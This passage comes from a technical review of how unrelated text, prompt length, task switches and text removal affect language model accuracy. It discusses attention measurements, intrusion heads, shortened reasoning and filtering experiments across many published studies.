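Below the threshold, the probability of the right code falls proportionally more than the attention mass. The slope of Liu's fit for Qwen2.5-1.5B implies that halving the attention cuts the probability to about 21% of its previous value, compared with 50% if the two were proportional. For OLMo-2-1B, it falls to about 6%.

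These correlations do not show that lost attention causes the errors. Liu did not intervene on attention, and contradictions in the prompts could produce much of the correlation without any misreading. If three other statements also give a code for the river and a model treats all four alike, attention on the evidence and the probability of its code both fall to a quarter, but no reader could answer that prompt with certainty. Once Liu's fit included attention, adding the number of conflicting statements explained at most another 4% of the variance, as one would expect if the conflicts lower both measures.

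In prompts without a conflict, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. This supports the account only weakly, but it isn't evidence against it, because the models made almost no errors on these prompts and so there was little variance to explain. The figures for length are also low partly because the longest prompts in the main set were at most four times as long as the shortest.

### Changing attention directly

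An intervention would be better evidence, and the simplest is to lower the softmax temperature. Dividing all scores by 0.9 widens every margin by 11%. In the worked example with 128,000 tokens of filler, this would raise the evidence's share from 0.74 to 0.88 when the filler is easy, and from 0.08 to 0.10 when a tenth of it is hard.

Gao and colleagues tried this temperature on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard filler. They suggest that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1 and that the change disrupted its other calculations. They do not mention restricting the change to the retrieval heads, so it probably also affected heads that do unrelated work. The result is therefore evidence against lowering the temperature as a quick fix, but it is a poor test of whether lost attention causes errors.

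A model trained with sharper attention can benefit from it. Veličković and colleagues sharpened attention by lowering its temperature only where it was widely spread. Without retraining, this raised their small network's accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. The same adjustment did not work well on an already trained Gemma 2B, but also using it during further training improved the model on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. Sharpening is also risky because it gives even more attention to a distractor that already outscores the evidence.

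Bansal and colleagues instead changed the queries, the lists of numbers that a model compares with each earlier token. Before the model answered, they briefly trained only the part that produces queries, using random stretches of the prompt. One task was to find the single faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. The table compares the unmodified Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before answering, with the same model after the update.

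| Log length (tokens) | Unmodified, accuracy (%) | Unmodified, attention on evidence | Updated, accuracy (%) | Updated, attention on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36.0 | 0.46 | 28.0 | 0.42 |
| 2,536 | 6.0 | 0.22 | 14.4 | 0.41 |
| 5,120 | 2.5 | 0.11 | 10.0 | 0.36 |
| 9,560 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 0.25 |

In the longer logs, the update raised both attention and accuracy. When the model had to find a bug in 10,000 tokens of code, the update raised accuracy from 10.0% to 20.2% and attention from 0.12 to 0.35. This is the best causal evidence for the account so far, although training on the prompt could also help the model in other ways.

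The table also shows that the updated model's accuracy fell by half between 512 and 2,536 tokens while its attention on the evidence hardly changed, so attention cannot explain that drop. A longer log has more entries to check, which makes the task harder even if the model attends to the faulty line. The attention figures are surprisingly high for an average over all layers and heads, given how few heads specialise in retrieval, so their absolute values call for caution.

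*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that a model's capacity predicted how well it retrieved several facts, but the average rate at which its attention degraded did not. Steering attention towards function words, such as prepositions, moved the attention as intended but had a marginal effect, a harmful effect or none. Neither result directly contradicts Liu's, because an average rate for a whole model does not measure the attention on the evidence in one trial, and function words are not the evidence.

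### Losses without competition

Masked filler is the clearest case that competition for attention cannot explain. A masked token receives no attention, so F is zero in the formula and the evidence keeps its full share of attention at any length. Accuracy still fell with masked filler in both Du and colleagues' experiments and Liu's.

Attention could still be involved. The formula assumes fixed margins, but with rotary encoding the scores change with the distance between the question and the evidence. A long gap could lower the evidence's score so far that the remaining visible tokens, such as the start of the prompt and the question, receive most of the attention. Liu reports no attention figures for masked prompts. If attention on the evidence fell in those prompts, the gap would be disturbing the scores, whereas if it stayed high, the error would have to arise in a later step.

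Some losses probably arise later. Rodionov and colleagues' models interpreted the problem correctly and did not use the Shakespeare text, but they stopped checking their work too soon. The formula doesn't describe when a model stops reasoning. It also assumes that one head looks up a single passage of evidence in one step, but a model adding three variables has to find several pieces of evidence and combine them correctly.

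## Unrelated text and changes of topic

A distractor can cause an error when the model gives the distractor's content as its answer. Unrelated text, such as an article about coral reefs in a prompt that asks about loaves of bread, contains no answer to the question, so any harm it does must have another cause. The harm is often small. In Gao and colleagues' tests, random Wikipedia passages barely affected the largest model on three of the four question sets. Other experiments have found larger losses, and some of them show how unrelated text changes the way a model works.

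### One question after different kinds of text

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used prompts so short that length can hardly be a problem. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin". They put other text in front of it and measured how the score of "Berlin" changed. A model computes a score for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If all other scores stay the same, a change of x in the score of "Berlin" multiplies its odds by e^x, as the last column shows.

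| Kind of text | Text in front of the question | Change in score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 122 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 0.10 |
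| Conflicting | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The longer sentence about computers hurt performance almost as much as the false statement about Munich. The sentence about Paris contains no information about Germany either, but it helped, probably because it shows the model that a capital city should follow.

The effect in the example is larger than the average effect. A lower score for the right answer does little harm if the scores of the wrong answers fall with it, as they often did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short unrelated statement lowered the right answer's score by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the best wrong token shrank by only 0.28. With an unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens, the lead shrank by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short statement raised the right answer's score by 0.52 and its lead by 0.33. By default, the researchers picked the most damaging short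 sentence for each question. The pattern was the same when they picked sentences at random, but the damage depended on the selection method.

### Where the answer loses support

Kukreja and colleagues measured the information that the model assembles at the word "Germany" and found that an unrelated sentence left it almost unchanged. The loss of information appears instead at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer.

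Part of the loss comes from a small group of attention heads that the researchers call intrusion heads. These heads attend to the unrelated text and add less to the right answer's score than they do without it. To see why, the researchers split each head's output into the part from the unrelated text and the part from the rest of the prompt.

In GPT-2 XL, an old model that shows the effect most strongly, the selected heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95. The unrelated text accounted for only 0.04 of this drop. The rest came from the other tokens, mostly the words of the question, which now contributed less support. The unrelated text mainly raised the scores of its own words, such as "computers", and did not directly lower the score of "Berlin". The other models showed a similar split but smaller drops, only 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B.

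Competition for attention is only part of the explanation. The unrelated text gained 0.09 of the intrusion heads' attention in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.08 of that came from the first token of the prompt, which carries little meaning, and very little came from the question.

The researchers also compared the unrelated text with neutral filler of exactly the same number of tokens. The extra support for words such as "computers" remained, so the content of the text caused it. Neutral filler reduced these heads' support for the right answer about as much as the unrelated text did. A clear difference remained only with the 100-token paragraphs, in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. With only the bare question for comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed the text's content for a drop that almost any added tokens produce. These results measure the selected heads' contributions, not the model's final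 score.

### What masking ten heads recovers

If intrusion heads cause errors, a model should make fewer errors when those heads cannot attend to the added text. Kukreja and colleagues tested this by blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model computes its next token. They chose the heads once for each model, using simple factual questions, and then applied the same mask to four other tasks. The mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the added text, ranging from 48.5% to 63.3% across the tasks. For example, adding one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the mask raised it to 59%.

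The mask can make answers worse, because it may block useful text. On factual questions where the added text stated the answer, a similar mask on twenty heads lowered the answer's probability by at most about 2%. The effect was larger in one test with PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that come with research abstracts. One extra abstract had raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%. Someone also has to tell the system which part of the prompt is context, since the mask does not determine what is relevant.

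The 57% includes recovered loss that came from distractors, because some of the added material in the four tasks is on the question's own subject, such as further medical abstracts. It therefore does not measure how much of the harm from unrelated text intrusion heads explain. On the simple factual questions, where the added text was unrelated, masking ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the right answer's score by only about 0.01. Unrelated text had lowered that score by more than 1, so most of the loss there must arise elsewhere in the model.

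### Harm that levels off after about 50 tokens

Kukreja and colleagues also varied the amount of unrelated text, using 1, 12, 50, 100 and 300 tokens. The right answer's score fell only until the added text reached about 50 tokens, or two to three sentences. The intrusion heads' attention to the added text levelled off at the same point. In these short prompts, the presence of unrelated text therefore matters more than its amount.

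The position and subject of the added text also mattered little. It lowered the score whether it came before, in the middle of or after the question, and whether it was about mechanics, the geography of another country or a different fact about the same country.

This result means that a drop in accuracy on long prompts may come mostly from the presence of unrelated text rather than its length. Suppose a model scores 90% on bare questions and 80% when 10,000 tokens of unrelated text precede them. If the first 50 tokens alone would lower the score by 8 points, the other 9,950 account for only 2 of the 10 points lost. Few of the long-prompt experiments include a version with just two or three unrelated sentences, although Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single sentence can be enough to cause errors.

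The levelling-off may not hold for longer prompts, because 300 tokens is very short. It also does not hold for passages that resemble the evidence. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68% of the questions correctly with only the two paragraphs it needed. It scored 70% with two more Wikipedia paragraphs, 44% with four, 22% with six and 18% with eight. These paragraphs add both length and competing content, so the scores alone don't show which kept lowering accuracy.

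### Shorter reasoning after unrelated text

For models that reason before they answer, the amount of unrelated text matters well beyond 50 tokens. In their Shakespeare experiments, Rodionov and colleagues found that such models check their work less after a long unrelated text. They also varied the length of the text on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shortened gradually as the text grew, by 18% with a few hundred tokens and by about 50% with much longer texts.

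Confidence rose in a similar way. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written without added text and had the model rate how likely its solution was to be correct. It chose the highest rating, "almost certain", for 62.0% of the problems with no added text, 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning was the same each time, so the extra confidence had no basis in the solution. Higher confidence would explain why models stop checking, but the experiment does not show that one causes the other.

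The effect is much stronger in long reasoning than in ordinary answers. The plays shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 53% when its reasoning mode was on, but shortened its answers by 19% when the mode was off. Asking for maximum effort helped only some models. With this instruction, accuracy on olympiad problems after the plays rose from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning was still 51% shorter than without the plays.

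A change of subject does not seem to be the cause. Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, so that the added text and the olympiad problem were both about mathematics. After this text, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 68.0%, each within half a point of its score after Shakespeare. Both models reasoned slightly less after the lemmas than after the plays. Both texts made the prompt long, and neither was needed to solve the problem. The researchers did not test neutral padding, so their results do not establish whether the added text must be meaningful to have this effect.

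### One earlier problem in the conversation

A long text is not necessary either. In another condition, the model had dealt with one independent problem earlier in the conversation. The table gives the results for the graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, question alone | After 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After one earlier problem | Accuracy, question alone (%) | Accuracy after one earlier problem (%) |
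|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 | 6,939 | 4,722 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 | 2,047 | 1,353 | 84.1 | 78.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 | 3,711 | 4,476 | 78.3 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 | 10,922 | 3,334 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 | 7,619 | 4,669 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

In four of the five models, adding one earlier problem to the prompt shortened the reasoning more than adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did. The earlier exchange must have been far shorter than the plays, so the number of added tokens predicts the effect poorly. The kind of task also stayed the same, since the model was solving a problem in both the earlier exchange and the current one.

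On the olympiad problems, by contrast, all five models shortened their reasoning more after the plays than after an earlier problem. Kimi K2 Thinking even reasoned slightly longer after an earlier problem than on the problem alone. Accuracy was 0.3 to 7.5 points lower after an earlier problem than on the problem alone.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same when reasoning gets shorter. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less after an earlier problem and lost 0.9 points, while Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned 58% less and lost 8.4 points. As with the plays, a model can probably skip checks on easy problems with little loss of accuracy. On programming tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 87% to 85% after the plays and to 81% after earlier turns, which shortened its reasoning from 22,837 tokens to 6,222.

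Models did worst on the olympiad problems when they received two at once. Gemma 4 31B fell from 72.7% to 52.8%. But a second problem doubles the work as well as adding text, so the drop is weak evidence of how unrelated text alone affects models.

### Switching tasks in a conversation

Users often ask a chatbot for one kind of help and then for another. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, built conversations of up to six exchanges about one task, such as judging whether film reviews were positive, and then asked a question from another task, such as algebra. They wrote the correct answers into the earlier exchanges so that the model's own mistakes could not mislead it. They then compared the model's answer with its answer to the same question asked without any earlier conversation.

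The table shows relative changes in accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions after six exchanges.

| Model | Algebra accuracy without conversation (%) | After news summaries (%) | After film reviews (%) | After questions about tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3 | −10.4 | +1.8 | −14.1 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | −7.6 | −9.2 | −7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.3 | −19.3 | −13.1 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | −22.6 | +12.2 | −8.5 |

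The test has only 99 questions, so Mistral-7B's relative loss of 22.6% amounts to about five questions. Three of the four models also started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the variation could be chance. GPT-4's losses are more informative, although they also amount to only four or five questions.

The test with film reviews as the final task is more reliable, because it has about 1,070 reviews and all the models score above 86% on it. Most switches raised or lowered accuracy on this test by less than 3%. The clearest loss was for Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy fell by 5.3% after algebra questions.

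Some changes of topic improved results. For example, GPT-4's answers to questions about tweets overlapped 26% more with the reference answers after a conversation about film reviews. A plausible reason is that the film-review exchanges contain one-word answers and led GPT-4 to reply more briefly, and brief replies score higher on this kind of measure.

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of sensitivity that needs no correct answers. It starts from the response r* that the model would give to the question u without any conversation, and measures how much less likely that response becomes after the conversation h:

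τ = average of ln(P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h))

A τ of 0 means that the conversation had no effect, and a positive τ means that it made the original response less likely. When Llama-2-7B was switched from algebra to film reviews, τ was 3.37, so the original response became about 29 times less likely on a geometric average.

A high τ means that the conversation changed the model's output, but it does not necessarily mean that the answers got worse. When Llama-2-7B answered algebra questions after other algebra questions, τ was 31.5, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4%. A response can be several sentences long, so a change in wording makes the original response less likely even if the chosen option stays the same.

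Any earlier conversation also makes the prompt longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of adding text. As a control, Gupta and colleagues replaced the earlier exchanges with random ones that the models had generated themselves. This did not affect accuracy on film reviews, but it changed accuracy on algebra for both models tested, most of all for Llama-2-7B. The researchers conclude that the change of task mainly causes the losses. The film-review results support this conclusion, but the algebra results do not, at least for Llama-2-7B, because unrelated exchanges without a particular task also lowered its accuracy.

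### Task switches with the same number of examples

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, gave every prompt a history to control for the effect of added text. They compared histories of one, three or five solved examples from the final task with histories containing the same number from another task. They tested four models that accept both text and images. The six tasks included captioning images and answering questions about them.

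Switching from text to image tasks lowered performance much more than switching from image to text tasks. Performance on an image task was 19% to 43% lower after five text examples than after five examples of the same image task. Performance on a text task was 1% to 8% lower after five image examples than after examples of the same text task. Whether the two tasks needed the same kind of reasoning made almost no difference.

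Length probably doesn't explain the losses on image tasks. An image usually takes up more tokens than a short text question, so the text histories were probably shorter than the image histories they replaced. But histories from the same task also serve as worked examples, so a model may perform worse after a switch because it lacks those examples. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from any harm caused by the unrelated text. More examples give more help, which could also explain why the difference grew from one example to five.

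Some of the difference comes from the form of the answers. GPT-4.1-mini's largest loss, 62.6%, occurred when questions about images followed multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its answers then averaged 3.69 words instead of 1.69, and answers are scored against short reference answers. In one case the benchmark did not accept "Yes, the leaves are large" where the expected answer was "yes", although a reader would have accepted it.

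### Changing only the topic

The evidence for a separate effect of topic is weaker than the evidence for an effect of task or answer format. For long texts, the comparison of Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas comes closest to isolating topic, and it showed no such effect. For conversations, none of the experiments described here varies only the topic of the earlier turns, with the token count held constant, and measures accuracy on the next question.

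In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) kept conversations at 20 turns and varied the topic by either ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before or shuffling them. They measured whether three open models repeated certain behaviours, rather than how accurate the models were. The behaviours were giving a wrong answer, refusing to answer, and agreeing with the user whether or not the user was right.

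Their measure adds the probability that a behaviour recurs in the turn after it occurs to the probability that it stays absent in the turn after it is absent. The sum is 1 if earlier turns have no influence and 2 if a behaviour never changes. The average was 1.31 with similar questions and 1.06 with shuffled ones. By this measure, a change of topic reduces the influence of earlier turns, which would help after a run of mistakes.

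However, similar questions tend to get similar responses regardless of what came before. A model that refuses one harmful request will probably refuse a nearly identical one, even when the first is not in its context. Simhi and colleagues checked for this in Llama-3.1-8B by keeping the final question the same and varying only what the model had done in the previous turn. The sums were then between 1.03 and 1.20. For the two sets of refusals they were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across the three models in the main test. So earlier behaviour does carry over, but much of the difference between ordered and shuffled conversations probably arises because neighbouring questions are similar.

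A change of topic could also cause errors if the model fails to drop the old topic. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined pieces of different conversations and asked ten models at each turn whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. Right after a change, no earlier turn is relevant. On one set of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B listed at least one old turn as relevant at 88% of the changes, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did so at 0.3%.

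A model could detect a change of topic and still treat the old turns as relevant. On a second set of conversations, all casual chats, GPT-4o-mini was the best of the ten models at detecting unannounced changes of topic, yet it listed old turns as relevant at every one of them. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in a conversation. Later changes have more turns before them, so this result again does not separate the effect of topic from that of length. Sinha and colleagues did not test how well the models answered the next question, so it is unknown how often the old turns would have led to a wrong answer.

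## What happens when text is removed

If added text causes errors, removing it should restore accuracy. Removal is also the first remedy most users would try on a long prompt. However, it is hard to tell from removal whether length or distracting content caused the errors, because any deletion both shortens the prompt and takes away content. A careless deletion also removes the evidence the model needs to answer.

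### Cutting the middle or cutting only filler

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortened the same prompts in two ways. One method cut text from the middle, regardless of its content. The other identified the text that the answer depends on and cut only the rest.

The main test used 240 prompts from BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts, such as which room Mary went to, through passages from old books. The model has to work out where a person or object is. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each method reduced the prompts to 25% of their original length.

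| Model | Score on full prompt | Change after cutting the middle | Change after cutting only filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.138 | +0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | −0.175 | +0.104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | −0.433 | +0.008 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | −0.613 | +0.017 |

Cutting the middle of the prompt lowered every model's score, but cutting only filler lowered none. Cutting the middle kept all the facts in only 0.8% of the prompts. Each question needs just a few of these facts, so more than 0.8% of the questions remained answerable, and GPT-5.5 still scored 0.31. But a researcher who only cut the middle would wrongly conclude that shorter prompts make models less accurate.

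Haiku and Sonnet scored higher when filler was removed, and their gains may be larger than the table suggests because a quarter of the prompts had no filler for the careful method to cut. If scores on those prompts stayed the same, Haiku gained about 0.11 and Sonnet about 0.14 on the others. Haiku scored 0.20 at full length, 75% and 50%, and improved only at 25%, where it scored 0.28. The scoring accepted only an exact answer on the first line of the reply, so some of the gain may come from changes in how the models formatted their answers.

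Opus and GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing. Arjmandi argues that these models already did so well on the full prompts that they had no room to improve. That fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus. On the second of the three question types, Opus scored 0.90 without filler and 0.40 in prompts of 32,000 tokens. When three quarters of the text in each of those long prompts was removed, its score was 0.35.

So Opus could have improved a lot, but removing most of the filler did not help. The remaining 8,000 tokens may do as much harm as 32,000 did. The facts also stayed scattered, because the careful method shortened the gaps between them without closing them. Each of these scores comes from only 20 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The median BABILong prompt had about 7,000 tokens, so the averages in the table are weak evidence about very long prompts.

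### Careful removal in other tasks

Arjmandi repeated the comparison on GraphWalks, in which the prompt lists the connections of a network and the model has to find the points within a given number of steps. The careful method deleted only connections that start from a point out of reach. These have the same format as the connections that matter, so deleting them removed many similar statements and also shortened the prompt. The median prompt had about 68,000 tokens.

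Removing text did not significantly change any of the four models' scores. Haiku's average rose by 0.083, but it scored 0.582 and 0.538 in two runs on identical full prompts, so variation between runs could account for about half of that gain. The other three models scored about 0.7 both before and after the removal. They may have failed the remaining problems for reasons unrelated to the deleted connections.

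On a third task, MRCR, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 even under careful removal. The prompt is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. The careful method kept every copy of the request with its reply, the opening examples, and the final question. Arjmandi suspects that the deleted turns contained context that helps the model.

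If that context were essential, the other models should have lost accuracy too. Opus lost 0.060, which could be chance, and Haiku gained 0.198, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Careful removal therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy, even when the remaining text includes everything the task formally requires. The repeated requests also stayed in the prompt, so the test measures only the effect of removing the weaker competitors.

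A fourth task, Oolong, has no filler to remove, because the model has to find the most or least frequent label in a list and every item affects the tally. Arjmandi removed items from the lists and scored each answer against those that remained. Although the prompt was shorter and there were fewer items to count, performance did not change significantly for any of the three Claude models.

### Removing hard passages or random ones

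Gao and colleagues designed their removal tests to separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors. They started with prompts of 131,000 tokens and removed about 20,000 tokens at a time until 27,000 remained. In the Filter Hard test, the prompt started as 80% hard passages and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only hard passages. In the Filter Random test, it started as 20% hard and 80% random passages, and they removed only random ones.

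Filter Random keeps about 26,000 hard tokens at every length. Filter Hard reduces them from about 105,000 to 21,000 when the prompt is cut to 47,000 tokens, and to fewer than 1,000 by the end. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still improved about as much with Filter Random as with Filter Hard down to 47,000 tokens. Filter Hard did better only below that length. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the prompt.

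The similar accuracy at 47,000 tokens is weak support for this because the two prompts have nearly the same composition at that length, with 44% and 56% hard passages. The rise in accuracy under Filter Random is better evidence. Every hard passage stayed in the prompt, so either the length or the ordinary passages must have been lowering accuracy.

The attention formula from the same work does not readily predict this result, because it implies that the two tests should have had clearly different effects. With the margins from the earlier worked example (8 for weak filler and 2.2 for hard filler), the evidence's share of attention stays at about 4% as Filter Random shrinks the prompt to 47,000 tokens, but rises from 1% to 5% under Filter Hard.

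One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues measured the margins on repeated sentences, not on random passages, which probably compete more strongly with the evidence. Nobody has measured the margin for random passages, but if it were 3, Filter Random would raise the evidence's share from 1.5% to 3.1%.

Their main experiment offers a check on this explanation. A 128,000-token prompt with 20% hard passages and a 32,000-token prompt with 80% hard passages both contain about 26,000 hard tokens, and random passages make up the rest of each prompt. Comparing the two imitates Filter Random, and swapping the percentages imitates Filter Hard. The main experiment also included Qwen3-Next-80B, which the filtering tests left out. The table gives average accuracy on Natural Questions, PopQA and HotpotQA.

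| Model | Fewer random passages, same hard tokens (%) | Fewer hard passages, same random tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3 → 69.8 | 59.2 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 → 49.8 | 27.7 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78.3 → 80.3 | 74.5 → 84.7 |

Removing random passages helped the two smaller models at least two thirds as much as removing hard ones. On TriviaQA, the fourth question set, Qwen2.5-7B gained 35.0 points from removing random passages and 29.5 from removing hard ones. The largest model gained only 2.0 points from removing random passages but 10.2 from removing hard ones, so the conclusion that filtering works mainly by shortening the prompt does not seem to apply to it.

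The first comparison tests the formula more directly when the removed text is repeated sentences instead of random passages, because the margin of 8 applies to repeated sentences. The formula then predicts almost no gain. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.5 points, Qwen2.5-7B 18.3 and Qwen3-Next-80B 1.7. The removed sentences contain almost nothing that could compete with the evidence, so length is the most likely cause of Qwen2.5-7B's gain. That model may handle distances beyond 32,000 tokens poorly, as An and colleagues found for other models at the far end of their context windows.

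The effect of removing text from Llama-3.1-8B's prompts depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, removing repeated sentences raised its score by 1.0 point and removing random passages raised it by 7.5, which suggests that the content of ordinary passages did the harm. On HotpotQA, removing only repeated sentences raised its score by 10.5 points. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

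### Shrinking everything in proportion

Gao and colleagues also tested proportional reduction, removing hard and easy passages together so that the prompt shrank from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while the share of hard passages stayed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the prompts got shorter. The researchers attribute this gain to length alone, because the mix of hard and easy passages did not change.

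Removing text while keeping the share of hard passages constant also reduces their number. At a share of 20%, the hard text falls from about 26,000 tokens to 5,000, or from roughly 210 passages to 43. At 80%, it falls from 105,000 tokens to 22,000. The shortest prompts contain about a fifth as many hard distractors as the longest, so the improvement could come entirely from having fewer of them.

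The attention formula shows how this could happen, because the evidence's share of attention depends on the number of hard tokens, not their percentage. If half the filler is hard and the margins stay the same, shortening the prompt from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 raises that share from 1.7% to 7.7%. The formula therefore predicts better accuracy without any separate effect of length.

Another result does support an effect of length. The accuracy curves for prompts with 20%, 50% and 80% hard passages largely overlap, although at any given length the 80% prompt has four times as many hard passages as the 20% prompt. The number of hard passages seems to matter little in this range, so it is a less convincing explanation for the gains from shrinking the prompt. However, the range excludes prompts with few or no hard passages, where Gao and colleagues had found that accuracy changes fastest.

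### Giving the model only what it needs

Other experiments replace the long prompt with a short one that contains the evidence. In the remedy tested by Du and colleagues, the model recites the evidence, then solves the problem from that recitation in a new, short prompt. On GSM8K problems containing 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Some of that gain did not come from shortening the prompt, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% on problems with no filler to remove. Reciting the problem, or reading it a second time, apparently helps by itself. The other 25.6 points came from a step that removed both the essays' length and their content. A third version, in which the model recites the evidence and then solves the problem with the essays still in the prompt, would show how much reciting helps in long prompts.

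On two question sets from RULER, the same method raised GPT-4o's score by at most 4.0 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% on the second set at 32,000 tokens. The gain on that set was 2.2 points at 128,000 tokens and 2.0 at 4,000. On the first set, it was zero at 128,000 tokens and 1.8 points at 4,000. If length caused most of the errors, the gain should have been largest on the longest prompts, unless GPT-4o also recited less reliably from them. The RULER prompts contain other documents that may be related to the question, so reciting removes distractors as well as shortening the prompt.

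The remedy also depends on the model reciting the evidence accurately. Du and colleagues left open models out of the RULER results because those models failed to recite the right evidence and then did worse than they had with the full prompt.

Chroma made a more extreme comparison with LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. It selected 306 questions whose full prompts average about 113,000 tokens, and made short versions of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. All the models did much better on the short versions. Letting models reason before answering improved results on both versions, but they still did better on the short ones. Chroma shows the scores only in charts.

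In one example, the user asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. The full conversation contains both dates, which are six days apart, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were missing. Replies like this account for much of the gap in the Claude models, which had the largest gap of any model family. They suggest that the models failed to find the evidence or were reluctant to answer when the prompt seemed ambiguous.

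The short versions are more than 300 times shorter than the full ones, they leave out distractors along with irrelevant conversation, and a person has already chosen what matters. Chroma describes the full prompt as adding a search step to the task. The comparison shows how much a user could gain from perfect selection, but not which of these differences produced the gain.

### A filter that keeps the most similar passages

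Perfect selection is rarely possible in practice. Ghaffari and colleagues tested an ordinary search filter, which they call a gate, with GPT-4.1. They took 100 HotpotQA questions that each depend on two paragraphs and added other paragraphs around those two to make prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. The filter used BM25, the search formula Gao and colleagues used to find hard passages, to pick the paragraphs that best matched the question. The model read only those paragraphs, in their original order.

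The first filter kept 16 paragraphs. The second kept 64, 128 or 192, depending on the length, so that it would keep both necessary paragraphs more often.

| Full prompt (tokens) | Accuracy with full prompt (%) | Accuracy with 16 paragraphs (%) | Accuracy with 64–192 paragraphs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 66 | 64 | – |
| 32,000 | 65 | 65 | – |
| 128,000 | 59 | 64 | 62 |
| 256,000 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
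| 512,000 | 57 | 59 | 64 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy barely fell in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, so filtering had little lost accuracy to restore. At 512,000 tokens, keeping 16 paragraphs retained both necessary ones for only 79% of the questions, which cancelled most of the benefit of filtering. Keeping 192 retained both for 93% and raised accuracy by seven points. That is a net gain of seven correct answers on 100 questions, which could still be due to chance.

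The benefit is clearer among the 79 questions whose evidence remained after the stricter filter. GPT-4.1 answered 59.5% of them correctly with the full prompt and 70.9% with the 16 paragraphs. Missing evidence cannot explain this difference, because both prompts contained all the evidence the model needed.

BM25 keeps the closest matches, so the most obvious distractors stay in the prompt and the deleted text is mostly weaker distractors. As with Filter Random, the improvement therefore more likely comes from reducing the length, or from removing thousands of ordinary paragraphs, than from removing the hardest distractors. The test can't separate the first two causes because the filter cut the prompt from about 504,000 tokens to 25,000 and from about 3,700 paragraphs to 192 in the same step.

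### Swapping text instead of deleting it

All these experiments compare a full prompt with a shortened one. To separate length from content, they would need a third prompt in which neutral text of equal length replaces the deleted passages. Comparing the full prompt with the third would measure the effect of content, and comparing the third with the shortened one would measure the effect of length. Liu made the first comparison using neutral and competing fillers, and Huynh and colleagues made it using black images.

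Gao and colleagues' main experiment contains all three kinds of prompt, although they did not use it for this purpose. The table starts from a 128,000-token prompt that is 80% hard passages and 20% repeated sentences. It compares deleting three quarters of everything with replacing all the hard passages. Results are again averaged over Natural Questions, PopQA and HotpotQA.

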